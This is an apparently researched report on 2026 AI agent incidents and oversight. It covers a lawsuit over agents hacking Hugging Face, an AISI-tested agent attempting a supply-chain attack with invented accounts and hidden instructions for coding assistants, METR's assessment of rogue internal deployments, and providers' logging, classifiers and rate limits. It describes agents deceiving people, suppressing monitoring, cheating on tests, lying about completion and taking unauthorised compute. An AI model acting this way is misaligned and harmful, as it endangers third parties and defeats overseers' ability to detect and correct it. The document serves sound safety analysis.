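California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court and accuses the company of creating a "public nuisance", a term in state law for conduct that endangers the public. He also alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its models. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

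The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents".

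OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Similar problems at other companies could affect what a court considers reasonable care, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI handled its own badly.

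*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report partly supports this claim. By 7 July, when the tests restarted, the company knew that agents taking ExploitGym had seized control of the package server, and it had investigated their message board. An internal team had also seen agents reach the internet in May. OpenAI can reply that it repaired the flaws it knew about and that the agents escaped through one nobody had discovered. But the state can still argue that OpenAI should have expected the agents to look for another flaw, even if it couldn't have predicted the one they found.

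## The AI Security Institute's agents on the open internet in July 2026

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package server before they could reach Hugging Face. In the same month, AISI gave its test agents access to the open internet, and some of them used it to attack real people. These agents were closer to the usual situation of a hosted agent, because an outside organisation ran the companies' models in its own scaffold, and the agents could open accounts and send messages as any customer's agent could. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

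### The test and the counts

The agents were working on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as compromising three connected environments and retrieving a final flag. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the providers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

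| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to how often agents went out of bounds. Mythos 5 did so in 21% of its runs. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, and a model that went out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a one in eight chance of staying in bounds for nine runs. The results therefore show little about any one of these models, although they make it very unlikely that all five go out of bounds as often as Mythos 5.

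### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target is expected to install. Looking for a way into the range, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise. It found a developer who had nothing to do with the test but whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the range's network records. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent wrongly concluded that infecting two of the developer's projects, myNetwork and myPhotos, would give it control of a machine in the range.

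The agent used an invented name to send myNetwork a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. It described the change as a crash fix, but the code would have installed malware. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted this and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent edited the code to look harmless, denied the accusation and kept asking the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second invented account to pose as a satisfied user who had checked the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so the second would seem independent.

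Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, asked Claude to help him evaluate it and confirmed that he was right. The maintainer then closed the request on security grounds. This goes beyond the persuasion experiments, because Demir was technically skilled, already suspicious and correct, yet one fake supporter still shook his confidence. This is only one case, but a less stubborn reviewer might have given way.

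The agent also emailed two developers under false names and sent five file transfers, some containing malicious downloads. SC Media reports that the agent's goal was to steal a GitHub login and approve its own change.

Other attempts targeted AI systems. On myPhotos, the agent posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for the developer's coding assistant to download and run a script. It also left a fake bot message for the next AI agent to read, claiming that its pull request had approval and was ready to merge. Willison describes one limited success, in which a suspicious user tested the malicious code in a sandbox and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox.

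These attempts all failed because people were careful. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The agent's mistake about its target did not protect the developer. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have been useless for the test but could have infected anyone who installed the project.

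### Accounts left for later agents

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

The handover also happened between different companies' models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub token, a string that works like a password, which "another lab's agent" had left in public. That agent was presumably running on Mythos 5. Sol used the token to check whether a machine in the range was regularly contacting GitHub, and registered accounts with outside network services. Its other unsanctioned action was to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

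This is direct evidence of a weakness in the bounded-harm argument. If Anthropic had cut off Mythos 5, the token would still have worked for an agent on OpenAI's model. No one had planned for the two to cooperate, and they didn't need shared weights, a shared provider or a private message board. But they had the same assignment, so they were likely to search in the same places and find the same things useful. An unrelated agent might have had no use for the token.

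METR's 2023 agents often failed to sign up for web services, but Mythos 5 created email addresses and several GitHub accounts, using proxies and the anonymity network Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. When GitHub suspended one account, the agent appealed. The accounts were free, and the agent never had to find a model, a machine or money because AISI supplied all three.

### Days to detect, an hour to contain

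The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, the day the evaluation started. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also suspended its access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

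Detection took more than two days and containment about one hour, so an instant shutdown after detection would have shortened the whole episode by about 2% at most. The timeline of the main attack alone covers 34.5 hours, during which the agent invented several people and argued with a real person.

AISI was also lucky in how it found out. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and without those restrictions AISI might have noticed later. Demir had recognised the malware, but he could not have known that a British government body was running the account behind it.

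OpenAI learned about its model's part from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert. OpenAI had let AISI turn the classifiers off, so this doesn't show how well it monitors ordinary customers. It does suggest that a provider that lifts its filters for a tester may be relying on the tester to notice trouble. AISI could stop the agents quickly because it controlled their machines, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left on the site.

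### How much the set-up explains

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had disabled the classifiers and put no limits on the network, and AISI largely concedes the point. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were publicity stunts for powerful models. That explanation is less convincing, because AISI is a government institute and was disclosing its own embarrassing failure.

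The missing classifiers might have blocked some of the malicious code, though a filter for hacking wouldn't necessarily catch a polite comment from an invented user. AISI says the models aren't commercially available in this configuration. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the disabled safeguards as those that Anthropic ships with general-release models such as Fable 5. Mythos 5 is a restricted model, so some of its approved users may also be working without these safeguards.

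An error in the prompts also contributed. In a number of runs, AISI gave agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one, which led them to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. OpenAI's agents had also faced impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions.

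AISI also never told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. It had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told not to deceive strangers. It already had some reason to doubt this, because it had published its findings on cheating in cyber tests four days before the evaluation began. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate at 12.6%.

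These faults explain how the agents could reach real people, and partly why they looked outside the range, but they don't excuse the conduct. The prompt authorised attacks on listed networks, and a person hired for the same exercise would have understood that this didn't include inventing a witness to discredit a student.

AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun work on monitoring that can block actions during a test. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing.

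### Whether the agent thought its victims were real

Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated "personas". If it sincerely believed this, it was confused about its situation, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The researchers restarted the task just before the agent submitted its malicious code, this time in a simulator with no internet connection. Long-running agents periodically summarize their history and continue from the summary, so the researchers could change what the agent "remembered" by editing it. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack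 would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence that the model was not simply confused. The researchers call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. Its most common argument was that the project was bait for an AI because it contained an instruction file for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although 2026 was the correct year.

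Six of the seven models in the main comparison sometimes attacked even after edits had led them to say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The replications were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one was right. Järviniemi and colleagues think this had little effect on the main findings for Mythos 5.

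Bad reasoning of this kind makes an agent harder to catch. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5, and its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's written reasoning described it as harmless. A provider that checks an agent's reasoning for bad intent may find only a mistaken belief that nobody is being hurt.

Most of what is known about the case comes from AISI and the two companies whose models it was testing. AISI announced in August that it planned an independent review by METR, and in October it was sharing the transcripts with METR. No findings from that review have appeared.

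### Simulations with GPT-6 Astra

In September AISI tested whether OpenAI's next model would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed and the internet appears to be available. Another AI model simulated the result of every command, so the agents could not reach anyone. The October investigation ran a similar evaluation on eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

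| Model | September test | October test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not included | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not included | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Not included | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not included | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not included | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks from Astra in early testing, it attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", this fell to 4 of 49. AISI's vague instructions in July therefore probably mattered, though even a clear rule didn't stop every attack.

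In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and each time it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated that message as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. If an operator leaves such a message switched on overnight, an agent could take it as consent to something nobody considered.

These results conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be correct, because AISI chose unusually frustrating tasks and ran them without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. But Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test didn't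 carry over to AISI's.

The main doubt is whether Astra attacked because it had recognised the simulation. In the October test, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Some of its evidence was wrong. For example, it once declared a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. The behaviour occurred in 12% of runs (60 of 499) in an earlier, less realistic version of the test, and in 29% in the more realistic version. If recognising the simulation were the main cause, the added realism should have lowered the rate. AISI also changed other parts of the test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

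The low scores also need careful interpretation. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which may explain their low scores. Opus 5 usually gave the right reason for stopping, that the attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it didn't attack. Many of Astra's runs also ended at a CAPTCHA or a failed attempt to get a disposable email address. For these models, sign-up checks on ordinary websites prevented some attacks that training should have prevented.

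## Outside assessments of rogue deployments inside AI companies

Sign-up checks on ordinary websites stopped some of the attacks in AISI's simulations. An agent that works for an AI company's own staff meets few such checks, because the company has already given it a model, machines and accounts. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), such agents usually inherit the permissions of the person who started them, and most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking for approval at each step. Some agents can therefore do whatever a research scientist at the company can do, including starting jobs on its computers without being billed.

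The company can in principle stop anything on its own machines, but no customer, bank or hosting company is watching as well. The company also put the agent to work, and it loses research time whenever it halts a job that turns out to be harmless. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its own use of its models is more likely to lead to a misalignment catastrophe than its customers' use.

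Testing a model shortly before its release comes too late to catch these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model might start a rogue deployment, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before the public can use it. The danger also depends on factors that testing the model alone can't measure, such as whether the company monitors all its agents and how staff respond to an alert.

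### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

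METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents are able to take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust. This conclusion is about what agents could have done in early 2026 and does not imply that any of them had done it.

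### What the agents were good and bad at

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

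One trial shows how uneven these abilities were. Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. 80,000 Hours reports that it made nothing in any of its four runs. METR's explanation is that agents do best when they can make many small attempts and quickly see whether each one helped. Programming allows this, but hiding from investigators mostly doesn't, because a failed attempt may give the agent away.

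The agents also seemed to have poor judgement about hiding. They gave incoherent justifications, and sometimes drew attention to their own sabotage by checking whether it had worked. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when they had to tell 16 effective plans for evading oversight from 16 ineffective ones, and inventing an effective plan is presumably harder than recognising one.

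### Levels of robustness

METR judged a rogue deployment's robustness by how hard the company would have to try to find it or shut it down. The table combines the conclusions in METR's progress report with 80,000 Hours' description.

| What the deployment has to withstand | What the agents would need to do | METR's judgement for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the person using the agent | Take about as much computing power as that person can use, and run agents on it | Plausible at all four companies |
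| An active investigation by the company | Hide a deployment of significant scale | Beyond the agents' ability |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | Keep running while the company removes it | Beyond the agents' ability |

The smallest deployment might have enough computing power for roughly one copy of a frontier model, which is a foothold but far short of the large population of agents in some threat models. To grow, it would have to keep its passwords working, set up backups and communicate with them, all without leaving suspicious traces. 80,000 Hours lists cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring among the things that could expose it. To stay hidden once an investigation began, it would need all those records to be consistent with one another.

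A rogue deployment is much easier to start than to sustain because the risk of detection accumulates with each action. If each action independently has a 5% chance of alerting somebody, ten actions go unnoticed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but fifty do so only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). The 5% is invented, and real risks would not be independent, since an agent that understands the monitoring could make every step less likely to be noticed. But an agent usually can't retry after getting caught, as it could in the component tests, and an investigator who notices one action will look back at the rest.

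The bounded-harm argument depends on how long the provider takes to notice the agent, which the first two levels concern, and how long it then takes to act, which the last level concerns. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made little effort to hide, but went unrecognised for more than a week. OpenAI could shut them down once it made that a priority. METR's assessment is therefore more reassuring about shutdown than about detection, and a small deployment could still do damage before anyone looked for it.

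### Evidence on motive

METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and on deceptiveness, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which would include experiments like Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

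Most of the evidence concerns cheating on hard tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead disabled the timer that measured its speed. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating. One model that found the answer key to its test made its own answer slightly worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

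AI companies report much lower rates of cheating in their system cards. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, because cheating becomes common only when a task is very hard or impossible. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor and 10% for the model before that.

In the incident closest to a rogue deployment, Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account whose password it had been given. The account had no credits left. The agent acknowledged that the task called for GPT-3.5 but noted that the scorer checked only the output. It then searched the internet for somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead.

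This was a trivial act, and the agent replaced only a tool, not the model it was running on. But it was short of computing power and found some that nobody had authorised, because that helped it finish the job. Companies usually give agents a limited budget, so the same reasoning could lead an agent to start extra copies of itself on the company's machines. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a mid-2026 model might start a rogue deployment.

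A motive of that kind would probably produce a deployment that ends when the task does. To hide from an investigation for weeks, an agent would need some reason to continue after its work was finished or cancelled. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Its evidence therefore supports a motive for small deployments far better than a motive for lasting ones.

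### Opportunity and the reading of agents' reasoning

METR's main reason for thinking safeguards could work was that the best models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. An agent that has to plan in writing can't easily hide the plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning. METR tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and the companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Real monitoring systems had also caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality.

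A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. The researcher estimated that the company might miss individual actions by such a model but would catch it within days or, at most, weeks.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal harmful behavior if the agent has convinced itself that it is doing no harm, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test a few months later. A company can reduce this problem by also judging the agent's actions, which is easier on the company's own machines than on a customer's.

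### Two pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 report on what its own models might do, its April update on Claude Mythos Preview and its full August report all treat "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as separate pathways to catastrophe. The August report lists eight pathways, and the other six include deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for future models, and interference with government decisions.

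The separation makes sense because the two pathways need different defences. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of May, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. An agent with one researcher's permissions would therefore have to persuade or deceive someone else before copying the weights. The rule does little to prevent a rogue internal deployment, which needs only the model's replies and some computing power.

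Yet Anthropic's argument about irreversible threats covers both pathways, which implies a less optimistic view of rogue internal deployment than the bounded-harm argument does. The difference is probably that Anthropic is describing a "persistent" deployment. One that has lasted long enough to interfere with monitoring or with the next model's training could cause harm that a shutdown wouldn't reverse.

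The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the August report breaks the overall risk into parts, which amounts to

Risk = Σ *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *uᵢ*

Here *i* runs over three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, *p* is the probability that it occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition, so the accuracy of its result depends on the estimates of *p*, *h* and *u*.

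The most important estimate is Anthropic's that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without leaving a written trace or disguising an action. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. METR's finding of poor stealth supports the estimate. But OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on tests undetected when instructed to, so weak covert capabilities may not remain a safeguard for much longer.

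Anthropic's earlier case for low risk also relied on Claude Opus 4 being unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of work without help, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed at the time that the risk was low. The August 2026 report's main claims no longer include general unreliability, which is now a poor argument for low risk because agents can finish weeks' worth of programming.

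Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report, which covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to thezvi, the company's individual claims would have supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that an assessment limited to public models would have missed. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't plan to release it.

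Several of thezvi's objections are persuasive. Anthropic argues that it would notice serious misconduct, but it found the Irregular incidents only in a later review prompted by OpenAI's troubles. Preparing for eight named dangers is also weak evidence that the company is ready for an unnamed one, because it chose its defences with those eight in mind. And the report concentrates on intentional harm, whereas agents caused much of the damage at OpenAI as a by-product of trying to pass a test.

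Testing before internal use can't settle these doubts. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. A 24-hour review is too short to observe an agent that may run for several days.

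### What the companies could withhold

METR describes its four-company exercise as a pilot not designed to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, perhaps because it expected an embarrassing result.

The participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. The companies had no right to veto the report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

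The need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected smaller decisions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. As a reader commented below METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

These pressures would tend to make the report milder, so they give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were possible. They matter more for the reassuring conclusion, which relies partly on what companies told METR about their safeguards. METR's own tests of the models independently support that conclusion, but they can't show how well a company would investigate.

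### The next round

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. No second four-company report seems to have appeared by early December. The existing report describes agents from before OpenAI finished training the internal model that took part in the July attack, so its upper limit on how robust a rogue deployment could be is out of date.

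METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. METR separately assessed automated research, which increases the number of agents that need broad permissions as a company hands more of its research to them. It received extensive non-public data for this assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

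The July attack increased the pressure for closer access. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about it in September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). That month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* noted that chief executives of frontier companies had committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. It recommended continuous assessment of agent monitoring, agents' permissions and model alignment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommended clear procedures for escalating serious findings. These would have been useful at OpenAI in June, when staff saw the warning signs and let the test continue.

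## Provider records: logging, rate limits, account bans and shutdown

Evaluators inside an AI company can point out weaknesses in its controls, but only the company can operate them. No provider seems to have published a case of finding and removing a rogue agent among its paying customers. The closest cases on record are of providers dealing with people who misuse their models, such as spies, fraudsters and rival companies with thousands of fake accounts.

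Providers write these records themselves, choose which cases to publish, and can describe only the users they caught. The records are therefore better evidence of how enforcement fails than of how often it succeeds, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

The provider's measures affect different parts of the damage estimate *r*(*d* + *s*) + *L*. Logging shortens *d*, the time it takes to notice the agent. Classifiers and rate limits reduce *r*, the rate of damage. Bans and suspensions determine *s*, the time it takes to act. None of them does much to reduce *L*, the damage from what the agent leaves behind.

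### Logging and review

Logging lets a provider find patterns that no single exchange would reveal, though it doesn't stop anything by itself. For example, in 2025 a group that Anthropic says was backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms, and split the job into small tasks that each looked legitimate. At the campaign's peak, they were making several requests a second. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

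Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It doesn't say when the campaign began, but the attackers probably had at least several days before that, because Claude was keeping track of work across sessions that spanned days. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract a database. The attackers could have used any account that stayed open through the ten-day investigation to do both many times.

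Sometimes a reviewer needs information from outside the logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In another case, a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

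The main drawback for honest users is the loss of privacy. Some customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their text. A filter can still check that text as it passes, but nobody can review it later if a suspicion arises. Anthropic found that a platform for virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve had used such an agreement to hide the virologists' questions. Resale through cloud companies leaves a similar gap, because the provider may know the reseller but not the person or agent using the model.

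Logging everything is also risky because the logs collect other people's secrets. The Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own Kimi model. Anthropic therefore received surveillance data and working passwords from people who didn't know they were using Claude. An agent that switches from Claude to a rival's model might also still be running on Claude, if the rival secretly forwards its requests.

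Monitors also have to cover the activity in which an attack could start. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these monitors did not run on the tests from which the agents attacked. OpenAI now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

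### Misuse classifiers

A classifier can act within a single exchange, before the model's reply does any harm. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier blocked every exchange related to the request.

The users responded by looking for a model that would answer. The developers of the platform for virologists built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version because the developers described the problem to it as excessive refusals. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The classifiers worked, but the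 users still got much of what they wanted. A rogue agent that lost access to the best model on one subject would be set back, but its plans would end only if no other model were good enough.

Classifiers are also weaker against users who can keep trying. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract its hidden reasoning. Anthropic reports that the vast majority failed, but the company used the few successful tricks in a much larger campaign. If a filter misses one attempt in a thousand, someone who makes 12,000 attempts can expect about twelve successes. The provider's best defence is to treat the blocked attempts as a warning and close the account, which is why a classifier works much better with review.

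Classifiers can hinder honest users whose work resembles an attack. During the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use American frontier models to defend itself, but their restrictions on cybersecurity work interfered. Platformer reports that the company had to use Chinese models instead. The agents attacking it ran without those restrictions, so the safeguards hindered only the defenders in this case.

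Anthropic tries to reduce this problem with a verification programme for people who do defensive security work, described in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It has reached a similar conclusion about biology, where it now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced skills only to users it has vetted. Its classifier can't reliably distinguish harmful intent from legitimate intent, so Anthropic deliberately let through research on new toxins that could become either painkillers or poisons.

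### Rate limits

A rate limit applies regardless of what the requests contain. Suppose an account may exchange 2 million tokens a minute with a model, and each agent uses 50,000 a minute. The account can run 40 agents at full speed, but a forty-first would have to wait or slow the others down.

Cost would usually stop such a group before the rate limit did. At 50,000 tokens a minute, an agent uses 72 million a day. At Claude Opus 5's input price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $360 without caching, so 40 agents would cost $14,400 a day. If 90% of the text got the caching discount, they would still cost about $2,700 a day. The rate limit therefore matters most when the agents aren't paying, because they are using a stolen key or working inside the provider.

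Spreading work over many accounts defeats per-account rate limits. Between May and July 2026, people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude up to nearly 3 million requests a day to train Alibaba's models on the replies. Anthropic traced the requests to more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Even at the peak, these accounts averaged fewer than 860 requests each per day, or about one every 100 seconds. An ordinary programmer's coding agent could easily exceed that rate, so honest customers would not have accepted a limit low enough to stop these accounts.

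A provider can set the limit for a whole organisation instead, but then it has to know which accounts belong together. Large customers also need high limits because they may run hundreds of their own agents, and anyone who steals such a customer's key gets the high limit too.

### Identity checks

Identity checks make each new account harder to get. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans the accounts of users who don't. It had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

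Identity checks would probably be more of an obstacle to an agent without human help than to a criminal gang. Every model failed AISI's simulated identity check in 2025, whereas gangs have real people, real documents and practice. One Russian-speaking criminal automated sign-ups at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, including their identity checks. The criminal also tricked people into completing genuine checks, then took over the verified sessions. Those companies were not AI providers, but nothing suggests that AI providers' checks are much harder to pass. Anthropic doesn't publish how many suspicious users fail its checks, or how many of those come back.

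An identity check doesn't help if the agent uses an account that somebody else has already verified. This includes the ordinary case in which the agent runs on the account of a customer who gave their real identity.

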